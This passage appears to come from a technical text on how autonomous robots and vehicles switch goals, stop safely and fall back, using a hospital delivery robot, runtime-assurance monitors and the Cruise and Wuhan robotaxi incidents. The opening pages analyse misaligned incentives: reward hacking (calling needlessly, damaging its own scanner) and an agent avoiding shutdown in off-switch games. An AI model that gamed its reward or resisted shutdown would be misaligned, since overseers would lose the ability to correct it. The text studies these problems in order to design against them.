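So far, the robot's reward has matched what the hospital wants. Suppose instead that the robot earns 50 points for each delivery and nothing otherwise. Even if the scanner is certainly faulty, the robot has an 80% chance of arriving without a collision. Its expected reward is 40 points for carrying on and zero for stopping, so it carries on.

If the hospital offered 45 points for stopping and calling, the robot would earn more by calling needlessly on a busy day, when it has only an 80% chance of completing a delivery. If the hospital gave points only for calls about a real fault, the robot could gain by knocking its scanner loose on a door frame. The planner described earlier did something similar when it repeated an action until the action failed, because failure led to an easier goal.

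Penalizing the robot for the actual harm removes both incentives. If it loses 10,000 points for a collision and gets no extra points for calling, it does best by following the switching threshold, and breaking its scanner only lowers its score. But the hospital has to detect every collision, including those the robot's own sensors miss.

Researchers have studied a more general form of this problem, in which people want to switch an agent off. In a 2015 paper on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction or shutdown, Soares and colleagues looked for a change to an agent's goals that would make it accept being switched off but otherwise leave its behaviour alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) says the best Soares and colleagues could achieve was an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Indifference is fragile,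 because a robot that was indifferent to calling for help would have a reason to skip testing its radio if the test used a little battery charge.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose making the robot uncertain about what people want. In their game, the robot tries to maximise the value of the outcome to a person, but doesn't know exactly what that value is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

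Suppose the robot thinks a delivery has a 90% chance of being worth 50 points to the nurse and a 10% chance of being worth −200. Acting at once is worth 25 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the nurse always makes the right choice, waiting for her decision is worth 45, because she allows the good deliveries and prevents the bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by letting a perfectly rational person decide, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

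The robot gains from waiting because the nurse's decision gives it information, so it gains less if she makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly more than about 31% of the time in this example, the robot does better to act at once. If the robot is certain that the delivery is worth 50 points, any chance of a mistake makes waiting worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

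*The Off-Switch Game* assumes particular forms for the robot's uncertainty and the person's errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any form of either and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises an earlier version of the game because the robot in it doesn't learn the person's preferences, and restates the problem in terms of signals between the two players.

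*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) raises a more serious problem for the hospital robot. It shows that when the person and the robot have different information, the robot may do best to avoid being switched off, even if the person is perfectly rational. For instance, a nurse who can't see the corridor may stop a delivery that the robot has good reason to continue. More communication never reduces the best result the two can achieve together, but limited communication can make the robot defer to the person less often.

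Plaut accepts that an agent with the wrong goals might misreport its uncertainty to avoid asking for help. He intends asking for help as part of training, in which designers make the agent uncertain about its objective, not as a way to catch a bad agent later. But even a robot with the right goals asks for help only when it is uncertain, and it may not be uncertain when its scanner is tilted.

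## Carrying out the switch in the agent's architecture

A decision to give up the delivery has no effect until the robot's software stops driving it towards the ward. How the software does this depends on its architecture, meaning how the designers divide it into parts and which parts can overrule others. Behaviour trees, BDI agents, goal-driven autonomy and the Simplex design each do this differently.

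The same fault can be traced through all of them. The hospital robot is travelling at 1.2 metres per second when its scanners first disagree, and a trolley may be 2 metres ahead. As calculated earlier, the robot has a little under 0.6 seconds to send the brake command. These numbers are again invented.

### Behaviour trees

Video-game developers used behaviour trees to control computer characters before roboticists adopted them. A behaviour tree arranges conditions and actions in branches, and the software works through it from the top many times a second. Each condition or action returns success, failure or, if it needs more time, "running".

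Two kinds of node connect them. A sequence goes through its children in order and stops at the first one that fails or is still running. A selector also goes in order, but it stops at the first child that succeeds or is still running. The hospital robot's tree might look like this:

```
Selector
├── Sequence: safety
│   ├── Is the fault flag set?
│   └── Selector
│       ├── Sequence: brake, back up to the wall, call the ward and wait
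│       └── Stand still and keep calling the ward
└── Sequence: delivery
    ├── Drive to the ward
    └── Hand over the medicine
```

While the scanners agree, the flag is off, so the safety sequence fails at its first step and the top selector moves on to the delivery. When the scanners disagree, the monitor sets the flag. On the next pass, the safety sequence reaches the braking action, which keeps running, so the selector doesn't move on to the delivery. The software then halts the driving action left over from the previous pass. At ten passes a second, the switch takes at most 0.1 seconds, in which the robot travels up to 12 centimetres. The robot doesn't reason about which goal to pursue, because the designers set the priority by putting the safety branch first.

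Suppose the designers had left out "Stand still and keep calling the ward", and a bed blocked the way to the wall. Backing up would fail, so the whole safety branch would fail. The selector would then move on to the delivery, and the robot would drive off with a faulty scanner.

Memory can cause similar trouble. If the top selector stored the delivery as its current task, it would return there on each pass without checking the flag. The sequence that brakes and backs up does need to store which steps it has finished, or the robot would brake again as soon as it started to reverse. The actions also have to report back quickly. If the route planner calculates for two seconds before it reports "running", the software doesn't check the flag during that time.

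Because the tree is so small, a model checker can go through every combination of reports from the nodes and confirm that the delivery never runs while the flag is set. It can't confirm that the flag is set when it should be, and the tree responds only to faults that somebody wrote a branch for.

### BDI agents and reasoning about intentions

The Procedural Reasoning System, which ran the robot that broke off fetching a wrench, is an early BDI agent. Programmers write such an agent in terms of beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). Georgeff and Ingrand explain that the system can hold several intentions at once, in an order of precedence, and can run one only when it has finished or dropped everything ahead of it. An intention may be active, suspended until something explicitly activates it, or suspended until a stated condition holds.

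The system also has metalevel plans, which are plans about its own beliefs, goals and intentions. They can, for instance, reorder the intentions by priority or by the time available. For the hospital robot, the switch could go like this:

1. The monitor adds the belief that the scanners disagree.
2. This belief matches the trigger of a plan to stop and test the scanners, so the interpreter (the program that runs the agent) puts that plan ahead of the delivery.
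3. The first step of the plan applies the brakes.
4. A metalevel plan suspends the delivery until a nurse releases the robot.

The condition in step 4 should require more than the scanners agreeing again. By default, the interpreter starts a suspended intention as soon as its condition comes true and suspends whatever else is running, so one good reading could interrupt the robot on its way to the wall.

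In the shuttle application, if a request for a pressure reading arrives while the system is checking a suspect pressure sensor, the system makes a metalevel decision to postpone the request until the check is finished. It may also tell whoever asked about the delay. A simpler program might have answered with a reading from the suspect sensor.

Georgeff and Ingrand also calculate how long the system can take to notice an event. In each cycle it carries out one basic action and then compares new events with the triggers of its plans. Let p be the longest time a basic action can take, t the time needed to match one event and n the number of events per second. If the longest delay is D, then up to n × D events arrive during it, so D = p + n × D × t, which gives:

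D = p ÷ (1 − n × t)

Suppose p is 0.1 seconds and t is 0.01 seconds. With 20 events a second, the hospital robot notices each one within 0.125 seconds. With 90 events a second, the delay can reach one second, which is too late for the trolley, and at 100 the formula gives no bound. A loose scanner mount might well produce such a burst of messages, so designers should calculate the delay for the worst fault rather than for normal operation.

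This bound applies only to the time the system takes to notice an event. The system can interrupt its metalevel plans after every step, so it keeps noticing events while it deliberates, but the deliberation can take any amount of time unless the designers limit it. Georgeff and Ingrand say such a limit is possible and leave building good time-limited decision procedures to further research.

When a plan fails, the system by default tries every other applicable plan for the goal once, then drops the goal unless a metalevel plan intervenes. This avoids endless repetition, but it suits a delivery better than a call for help. If the robot tries the radio and the hospital's wireless network once each without success, it should keep trying, and the designers would have to write a metalevel plan to make it do so.

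### Why an abort needs a clean-up plan

In *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2010) set out a general framework in which an agent may drop, abort, suspend or resume a goal at any time. They note that maintenance goals, which require the agent to keep some condition true, behave differently from goals that it can complete. The hospital robot never completes its goal of keeping its distance from people, so it should hold that goal even when nobody is near.

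Suppose the scanner fault occurs just after the robot has signalled a lift to hold its doors open and told the ward that the medicine is coming. If the software only deletes the delivery goal, the ward keeps waiting for the medicine. The lift also stays out of use, because the step that would have released it was later in the delivery plan, which was deleted with the goal.

The robot therefore needs a separate plan for aborting, because it can't undo every step of the delivery. It can release the lift, but it can't unsend a message, so it has to send a correction. The clean-up also depends on how far the delivery had got. Designers can attach a clean-up action to each step that leaves a lasting effect and have the software keep a list of the steps it has completed.

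Clean-up also has to work when the robot's equipment is damaged. If the robot is standing in the lift doorway, it has to move out of the way before it can release the lift, perhaps without a reliable view of its surroundings. The robot should brake before any clean-up, and carry out a clean-up action only if the ranking of its goals permits the risk.

*Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) reports that Harland and colleagues' 2014 model includes aborting among a goal's possible states, along with pending, monitoring, active and suspended. Treating aborting as a state makes sense because an abort with clean-up takes time, and the agent needs to know that the abort hasn't finished.

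Suspending a delivery takes some of the same care, since the robot shouldn't hold a lift for an hour either. While the delivery is suspended, a nurse may collect the medicine, or it may become too warm to use. The robot therefore has to recheck whatever the rest of the plan relies on before resuming.

### Goal-driven autonomy

So far the robot has followed a plan that somebody prepared for this fault. Goal-driven autonomy is a way for an agent to form a new goal when something unexpected happens. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, describes four steps, which the hospital robot might go through as follows:

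1. Discrepancy detection: the agent notices that its front scanner measures 4 metres and its rear scanner 2.
2. Explanation: it forms a hypothesis about the cause, such as a loose mount on the front scanner.
3. Goal formulation: it generates a goal that fits the explanation, such as standing by the wall with a nurse informed.
4. Goal management: it updates its list of pending goals and chooses which one to plan for next.

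Aha points out that none of this is necessary if the designer can give the agent a rule that assigns a goal to every situation it could meet, because the agent then only has to look up its goal. A tilted scanner in a corridor is foreseeable, so a branch in a behaviour tree is enough. Goal-driven autonomy is more useful if the wheels slip on spilled floor polish and no branch covers slipping.

It may also be too slow for the trolley. Since testing the scanners takes ten seconds, the robot must brake before it looks for an explanation.

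Robert Bobrow and colleagues describe a simulated car that shows what such a switch can achieve, in a workshop volume also called *Goal Reasoning* (edited by Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila, 2013). The car is following a route through city streets when it meets a patch of ice in a turn. With only its ordinary control program, it turns the wheel further when it loses grip, and crashes into the building on the far corner.

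A second version of the program compares the car's movement with the movement the program predicted. If the failed prediction involves the same actions the program would use to get back on course, it suspends the route goal and prioritizes its background safety goals. The car steers in the direction it is sliding and brakes until it regains control. It misses the turn but stops safely beyond the ice, then resumes the route goal and plans a new way. It also adds ice to its list of hazards and drives around the next patch.

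The program detected that it had lost control and already had rules for regaining it, so it didn't need a concept of ice. This is promising for robots with unfamiliar faults, but the evidence is a demonstration with no success rates. Bobrow and colleagues also say they didn't address how the quality of an explanation should affect the choice of a safe response. For example, the program might have to decide whether the road is icy or the brakes have broken.

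*The Rational Selection of Goal Operations and the Integration of Search Strategies* (Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of an underwater vehicle that surveys 25 areas of a simulated reef for concentrations of fish. Remoras, which are fish that cling to larger animals, attached themselves to the vehicle, and each one halved its speed. Currents also pushed the vehicle off course, and in some tests barriers blocked its way.

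After each surprise, the vehicle could either turn to another goal on its list or form a new one, such as swimming backwards to shake off the remora. One program formed a new goal if the surprise would also affect the next goal on the list, and otherwise moved on to that goal. The vehicle therefore removed a remora, which slows down every survey, but went somewhere else when it met a barrier, which blocks only one area.

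Each program's score was its F1, which combines the share of fish concentrations the program found with the share of its reports that were correct. The maximum F1 is 1.

| Surprises | Always picks another goal | Always forms a new goal | Chooses by which goals are affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remoras and currents | 0.760 | 0.766 | 0.908 |
| Remoras, currents and barriers | 0.697 | 0.765 | 0.872 |

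The test also makes sense for the hospital robot. Moving on to the next delivery won't help if the scanner is tilted, because the tilt affects every delivery, whereas a locked ward door affects only one. However, the score measures fish found rather than harm avoided. A safe control mode was one of the possible responses to an unknown surprise, but the results don't show its performance separately. The goal reasoning had also run only in simulation.

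Aha notes that the four steps do not explicitly cover suspending or revising a goal whose plan has stopped working. To fill this gap, Roberts, Vattam and colleagues, in *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics*, proposed a goal life-cycle with several ways of responding to an event. Applied to the scanner, they would be:

- Continue, because the event doesn't affect the delivery.
- Adjust the expectations, so that a larger disagreement between the scanners counts as normal.
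- Repair the plan, for example by lowering the speed.
- Make a new plan for the same goal, such as a route the robot can drive in reverse.
- Defer the delivery and keep it for later.
- Form a new goal, such as standing by the wall.

Only deferring the delivery or replacing it with a new goal can lead to a goal switch. Adjusting the expectations is the most dangerous response here. Roberts and colleagues use the example of a vehicle that drifts off its preferred path, widens the limits it will accept, and then ignores any later drift within them. A hospital robot that did this with its scanners would suppress its own warning of a fault.

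Rizzo and colleagues built an agent around this life-cycle. It forms goals and plans how to achieve them using hierarchical task networks, which break a large task into smaller ones until only basic actions remain. The agent puts each new goal on top of a stack and always pursues the top one. It defers the goal it was pursuing before, which stays in the stack so the agent can return to it later.

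In the simulation, a boat collects 18 tsunami survivors from the coasts of nine islands, two at a time, while waves may knock passengers overboard. When the boat reaches its base with fewer people than expected, it defers its survey and goes back to look for them. With no time limit, this boat took longer than a version that never went back, but it saved many more people when waves covered at least 10% of the map. With a limit of 1,000 time steps, the two versions did almost equally well, and going back helped slightly only in the roughest water. The boat detects the loss only when it unloads, so an earlier check would probably help.

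In a second simulation, a central controller assigned survey areas to two aircraft. An aircraft that couldn't finish an area in time had to report this before the controller could give the area to the other aircraft. The more often messages failed, the fewer areas the controller reassigned and the less the aircraft surveyed. A hospital that put goal management on a central computer would have the same problem, because a robot that lost its radio couldn't receive a new goal.

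The stack also has a safety weakness, because it puts the newest goal first. If the pharmacy sent a new order while the hospital robot stood by the wall, the order would go on top and the robot would set off. To prevent this, the designers would have to write the rules for forming goals so that the robot checks for a safety problem before accepting an order.

### The Simplex design

In these designs, much the same software pursues the task and decides when to stop. The Simplex design, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, leaves the decision to stop to a separate, simpler part. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way of combining two programs so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

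*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct, but can't prove it for a fast one. They restrict the fast program so that it can only rearrange the items, not add, change or delete any, and then run a quick check that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program runs late, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct, even if the fast program contains mistakes.

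A robot usually can't check in this way whether a steering command is correct, but it can check whether the trusted program could still keep the machine safe after the command. The system allows the command if the trusted program could do so, and rejects it if there is any doubt. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal control software is complex and new to that aircraft, while its secondary controller derives from the older and simpler control laws of the 747. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the secondary controller can handle.

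Runtime assurance is a broader term for systems that check an unverified controller's commands and replace them when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual parts as a monitor and a backup controller. The unverified controller can be a neural network, an ordinary program or a person.

### The recoverable region

The backup controller is useful only if it takes over while the system is still in the recoverable region. This is the set of states from which the controller can bring the system to safety without breaking a safety limit on the way. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading toward a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but it is outside the region because it can no longer avoid the wall.

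For a robot that approaches an obstacle and can only brake, the edge of the region is the braking distance, v² ÷ (2a), which is the second part of the stopping distance calculated earlier. For the hospital robot at its normal speed, this is 0.72 metres. If the monitor waited until the trolley was that close, the robot would travel another 0.6 metres in the half second its brakes take to respond. It would have 12 centimetres left for braking and would hit the trolley at about 1.1 metres per second, almost its full speed.

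So the monitor has to act while the robot is still well inside the region. The delay brings the distance to 1.32 metres. If the designers add 10 centimetres for the time between checks and small measurement errors, the monitor should apply the brakes at 1.42 metres.

A partial failure can also shrink the region. If the brakes work at half strength, the robot needs 1.44 metres for braking and 0.6 metres for the delay, or 2.04 metres in all. The trolley is 2 metres away, so the robot has already left the region by the time its scanners disagree. A monitor still set for full braking would not act until the trolley was 1.42 metres away, which would make the collision worse. The designers therefore need to recalculate the region for a loss of braking power or have a lower speed limit ready.

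The tilted scanner can also make the monitor fail. If the monitor uses only the front scanner, the readings won't trigger braking, even if the monitor's program is flawless. Simplex protects against mistakes in the complex controller, but not against a sensor that gives both parts wrong readings. The monitor would work here if it always used the shorter of the two scanners' readings.

For simple machines, engineers can calculate the region in advance. For complicated ones this may be impractical, so the monitor can instead simulate, while the machine runs, what would happen over the next few seconds under the backup controller. It checks that the simulated path is clear and ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still or, for an aircraft, circling in clear air. Hobbs and colleagues note that longer predictions are more sensitive to errors in the model.

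Simplex normally requires engineers to prove in advance that the backup is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that proof. The switching program must still be trustworthy. In *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016), it is a verified component whose functions include guaranteeing that the system never enters an unsafe state.

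The main advantage of this approach is that the safety proof doesn't depend on the complex controller. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the proof gets no harder as that controller becomes more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they change the controller. Hobbs and colleagues add that designers should still have some confidence in the complex controller. The proof holds only to the extent that the real machine behaves like the model.

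A separate monitor that brakes the robot may only limit how it pursues its task, without switching its goal. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the state is safe again, from latched ones, which keep it until some release condition holds. A hospital robot with an unlatched monitor would brake for the trolley, wait for a porter to move it, and drive on to the ward with its scanner still faulty. With a latch, the robot would stay stopped even after the way was clear.

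### The four designs compared

The times in this table are for the hospital robot.

| Design | Who decides to switch | How fast | What engineers can verify | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour tree | The designers, by the order of the branches | Within 0.1 seconds, if every action reports back quickly | That the delivery never runs while the fault flag is set | No response to a fault without a branch |
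| BDI agent | The agent, using prepared plans and priorities | 0.125 seconds to notice, longer in a burst of events or if it deliberates | A limit on the time to notice an event | May deliberate too long or resume too early |
| Goal-driven autonomy | The agent, using its explanation of the surprise | Ten seconds or more, if it has to run tests | Little in general, because it depends on the methods chosen for each step | A wrong explanation can lead to a wrong goal |
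| Simplex | A separate monitor, using the recoverable region | In time to stop, if the distance is right | The backup controller and the switching rule, for a given model of the machine | Shared sensors and a model that a fault has made wrong |

### Should the agent reason about safety?

An agent that reasons about its safety goals can respond to situations that nobody listed. Suppose the hospital robot has stopped because of its scanner and is blocking a fire door when a fire alarm goes off. A braking monitor calculates distances and speeds, so it treats a stationary robot as safe. An agent that knows what fire doors are for could work out that it should move. Adding a rule about fire doors to the monitor would solve this case, but each new rule makes the monitor harder to verify, and other unlisted cases would soon come up.

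However, an agent cannot reason its way to a safety goal if the part that reasons has failed. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The pilot presumably wanted to avoid crashing, but he was unconscious and could not act. Hobbs and colleagues recount that an automatic system detected an imminent crash, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

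Software can fail just as completely. When Remote Agent's executive deadlocked on Deep Space 1, no goal in its planner could have ended the deadlock. A subtler failure occurs when the reasoner keeps running with a wrong model, as when the simulated car followed its model and steered further into its slide. The car's second version escaped the slide because it could detect that the model was wrong, but that check can fail too.

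A separate monitor protects better than reasoning against a known danger that leaves little time, such as a collision. Reasoning is more useful once the robot has stopped, when it has time to choose among several ways of standing still or moving away. The difference between the two approaches is also smaller than it first appears, because the car on the ice relied on prepared rules for steering and braking and worked out for itself only that they applied.

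### Putting the designs in layers

A designer can combine all of these methods in one robot. The hospital robot might have a braking monitor with its own processor at the bottom, a behaviour tree for foreseeable faults above it, and a goal-reasoning program at the top for everything else.

When the scanners disagree, the tree sends the brake command within 0.1 seconds, and the robot stops 56 centimetres short of the trolley. If the tree has frozen, the monitor acts when the shorter reading falls to 1.42 metres, and the robot stops 10 centimetres short. Once the robot has stopped, the goal-reasoning program has time to test the scanners, clean up after the delivery and choose what to do next.

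For this to work, the upper layers must not be able to disable the monitor. Sha says that engineers have to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault it is meant to handle. A separate processor helps with the first two. If the monitor shared a processor with the route planner, a planner stuck in a long calculation could delay the brakes.

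The monitor also has to notify the layers above it when it acts. Otherwise the goal-reasoning program would detect that the wheels aren't turning as planned, and might attribute this to carpet or a stuck wheel and request more power. The monitor would block the request, but the robot would still be working on the wrong problem.

The latch needs a similar arrangement. If the monitor holds the brakes until a nurse arrives, the robot can't back up to the wall and may block the corridor. The designers could let the monitor release the brakes for slow reversing once the rear scanner passes its test, with the recoverable region recalculated for that direction. The upper layers could then choose the route to the wall, and the monitor would still stop the robot if someone stepped behind it.

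## Reaching a safe state and leaving it again

The hospital robot has braked to a stop in the middle of a corridor, 56 centimetres from a linen trolley. It isn't in a safe state yet, because a porter may come round the corner with a bed. The robot still has to choose where and how to wait, and later whether to set off again. The hospital numbers are again invented.

### The range of fallbacks

| Fallback | Example | What must still work | How it can do harm |
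| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue with limits | Drive to the ward at half speed | Enough sensing to stop in time at that speed | A second part may fail on the way |
| Retreat | Reverse to the wall or the dock | Motors, brakes and a view of the way back | The robot moves while its condition is uncertain |
| Hold position | A drone hovers | Power and continuous control | The battery runs down |
| Put down the load | An arm sets a hot pan on the bench | The gripper and a clear surface | The load may end up in someone's way |
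| Stop | Brake and stand still with the power on | Brakes | The robot may block a corridor or a lane |
| Shut down | Cut the power | Brakes or joints that hold without power | The robot can no longer see, move or call |

A robot often uses several of these in turn. The hospital robot stops first, then reverses to the wall, and shuts down only after a nurse has taken the medicine.

The robot's remaining abilities limit which fallbacks it can use. If its rear scanner has failed too, for example, it can't reverse safely. The choice among the remaining fallbacks depends on the surroundings and the time available. Suppose standing at a blind corner carries a collision risk of 1 in 2,000 per minute, while reversing to the wall carries a one-time risk of 1 in 500 and leaves the robot out of everyone's way. If a nurse can arrive in under four minutes, the robot should stay where it is. If she will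 take ten minutes, staying carries a risk of about 1 in 200, so the robot should reverse.

### Where stopping is the hazard

An aeroplane can't stop in the air. If its engine fails, it has to keep enough speed for its wings to carry it, so its fallback is to glide to somewhere it can land. A drone with rotors can hover, but only until its battery runs out. A balancing robot should sit or kneel before it cuts the power, or it may fall onto the person who pressed its emergency stop.

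A car can stop almost anywhere, but the vehicle behind it may not be able to stop in time. Suppose two cars are driving at 50 kilometres per hour, 15 metres apart, and the first brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It stops in about 12 metres. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at the same rate, the second car hits the first at about 35 kilometres per hour. If the first car had braked at 3 metres per second squared, the second, still braking at 8, would have stopped in time. Gentle braking is therefore safer when the road ahead is clear, but a car that has lost its view of the road can't detect whether the road is clear.

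*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of this problem. A remotely driven car lost its radio link on a city street and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. The researchers varied the braking and the following vehicle's reaction time, and concluded that straight-line braking was an unsafe fallback under their assumptions.

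### How spacecraft and drones fall back

A spacecraft that detects a serious fault usually enters safe mode. It turns off equipment it doesn't need, points its solar panels at the sun if it has any, and waits for commands from Earth. This works because most spacecraft can wait for days without hitting anything. Engineers then find the cause and return the craft to normal operation.

Waiting is a worse option when the task has a deadline. NASA's New Horizons probe went into safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before its Pluto flyby. Controllers traced the problem to a timing flaw in its commands and resumed science operations on 7 July. For the days around the flyby, the team had set up the probe to recover from faults without help and rejoin its observation schedule, because it could not turn back for observations it missed while waiting for instructions.

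Drones have a procedure for one partial failure, the loss of the radio link to the pilot. The drone may continue along a planned route, circle at a set point, land, or return to where it took off. Its operator chooses the response before the flight. Air traffic controllers need to know the response too, because they can't give instructions to a drone that has lost its link, but they can move other aircraft out of its way. In the United States, such a drone can transmit the transponder code 7400 to tell them that the link is gone. A drone that chose its own route after losing the link might find a better one, but controllers wouldn't know where to expect it.

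### The minimal risk condition in automated driving

Standards bodies use separate terms for an automated road vehicle's stopped condition and the way to reach it. SAE J3016, a widely used classification of driving automation, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition. A person or the driving system may bring the vehicle to this condition to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue.

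The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines a minimal risk manoeuvre as one that aims to minimise risk in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), international standard 23793-1, describes it as the driving system's automated fallback for reaching a minimal risk condition. The standard classifies these manoeuvres and covers the straight stop and the in-lane stop in detail. A separate draft covers stopping on the road shoulder.

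The final draft of ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* excludes failure detection and the decision to start a manoeuvre, because the industry had not agreed on how to classify the many possible triggers.

The documents also differ in how they classify a stop in a traffic lane. ISO counts it as a minimal risk manoeuvre. According to Brettin and colleagues, SAE J3016 gives such a stop as an example of a "failure mitigation strategy" and distinguishes this from reaching a minimal risk condition. A manufacturer that reports how often its cars reach a minimal risk condition should therefore say which stops it counted.

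### Why the least risky condition may still be unsafe

A minimal risk condition is only the best option the car had. If a car loses its steering on a motorway, its best option may be to stop in its lane, where a lorry could still hit it. Brettin and colleagues cite a taxonomy by Stolte and colleagues, in which a minimal risk condition doesn't count as a safe state if its risk is higher than people accept. The EU definition blurs this distinction by describing the minimal risk condition as a safe condition.

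A 2021 paper by Gyllenhammar and colleagues proposes a way to deal with this. As Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, summarise it, designers should rank the possible conditions by how restrictive they are. To judge whether a condition is acceptable, they should consider how often vehicles end up in it, how risky the position is and how quickly somebody resolves it. One way to combine these is:

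risk per trip = stops per trip × (risk of the manoeuvre + risk per minute × minutes until resolved)

Suppose the hospital robot stops at a blind corner on 1 trip in 500 and waits there ten minutes for help, at a risk of 1 in 2,000 per minute. Braking itself adds almost no risk. These stops add a risk of 1 in 100,000 to the average trip, well below the hospital's limit of 1 in 10,000. If help took 100 minutes, the stops would use up the whole limit.

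The designer can therefore reduce the number of stops, make them happen in safer places and speed up the rescue. But an average can be low even when some stops are in very dangerous positions, if those stops are rare, just as a weighted sum can let twenty deliveries outweigh a collision. The hospital should therefore also limit the risk of any single stop.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

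On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and stopped. It then began to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres, at up to about 11 kilometres per hour.

Cruise explained the error in a recall report filed the following month with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. The car's collision detection software had classified the crash as a side impact. The prepared response to a side impact was to pull out of traffic, so the car did that when it should have stayed where it was.

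The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash for a review that Cruise commissioned and published in January 2024. It found that the pedestrian's feet and lower legs were in view of one of the car's cameras from the impact until the car finally stopped, but the software did not identify or track her. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had hit the car and would not have driven on without checking.

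Pulling over is often a good fallback after a minor crash because it gets the car out of traffic. Here it did harm because it relied on the car's incorrect assessment of the collision. The car had also just hit a pedestrian and lost track of her, but it proceeded as if detecting nobody meant that nobody was there.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that a person is under the car, and that moving would almost certainly injure them badly. Suppose also that staying in the lane for five minutes carries a 0.1% risk of an equally bad crash. Moving is then about ten times as dangerous as staying. After a collision, a car should therefore stay still until it has positive evidence of where the person is. If it can't get that evidence, someone has to look for them.

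Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their software so that the cars would stay still after such a collision. It estimated that, before the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Road testing can easily miss a fault this rare, so designers need to look for it by examining the assumptions behind each fallback.

### The Wuhan outage

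On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis stopped on roads across Wuhan and created a danger by staying there. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu. Police began to receive reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). In a preliminary investigation, police found that a "system malfunction" had stopped more than 100 cars, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

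Police reported no injuries. Gioino (2026) writes that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped cars. Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan the next day.

The outage affected other companies too. China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences in April and resumed only after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). By early August, people could again hail Baidu's cars in some outer parts of Wuhan. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) noted on 5 September that Baidu had still not published the cause of the outage or the changes it had made.

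Unofficial explanations conflict. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, attributes the stop to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. *200 robotaxi tê liệt giữa đường, Trung Quốc dừng cấp phép xe*, on the Vietnamese site Kiến Thức, cites a source who said that Baidu's engineers had ordered the cars to stop so that they could collect data, and puts the number of stopped cars at about 200. Neither account has been officially confirmed.

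If the first account is right, the cars' own sensors, motors and brakes were presumably working, and many of the cars could have driven themselves to the side of the road. The fallback they followed suits a car with broken steering much better than one that has only lost its data link. According to 凤凰网科技, the draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, requires a car to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance with its own on-board system.

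The number of cars also made each stop worse. Suppose a company has ten recovery crews and each needs 15 minutes per car. A single stranded car waits 15 minutes. If 100 cars stop at once, they wait more than 80 minutes on average, and the last ones wait two and a half hours. A safety assessment that looks at one car at a time would miss this because it assumes that the crews are free. Kröger and Brettin note that a road shoulder may not have room for several cars from the same fleet, so even pulling over might not have been enough.

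### Planning so that a fallback stays within reach

A robot can't fall back to a place it can no longer reach. One solution is to check for a fallback before every movement. Ten times a second, the hospital robot could do the following:

1. Plan the next short movement towards the ward.
2. From where that movement would end, look for a path that brings the robot to rest in an acceptable place without hitting anything.
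3. If there is such a path, store it and make the movement.
4. If there isn't, follow the path stored in the previous round.

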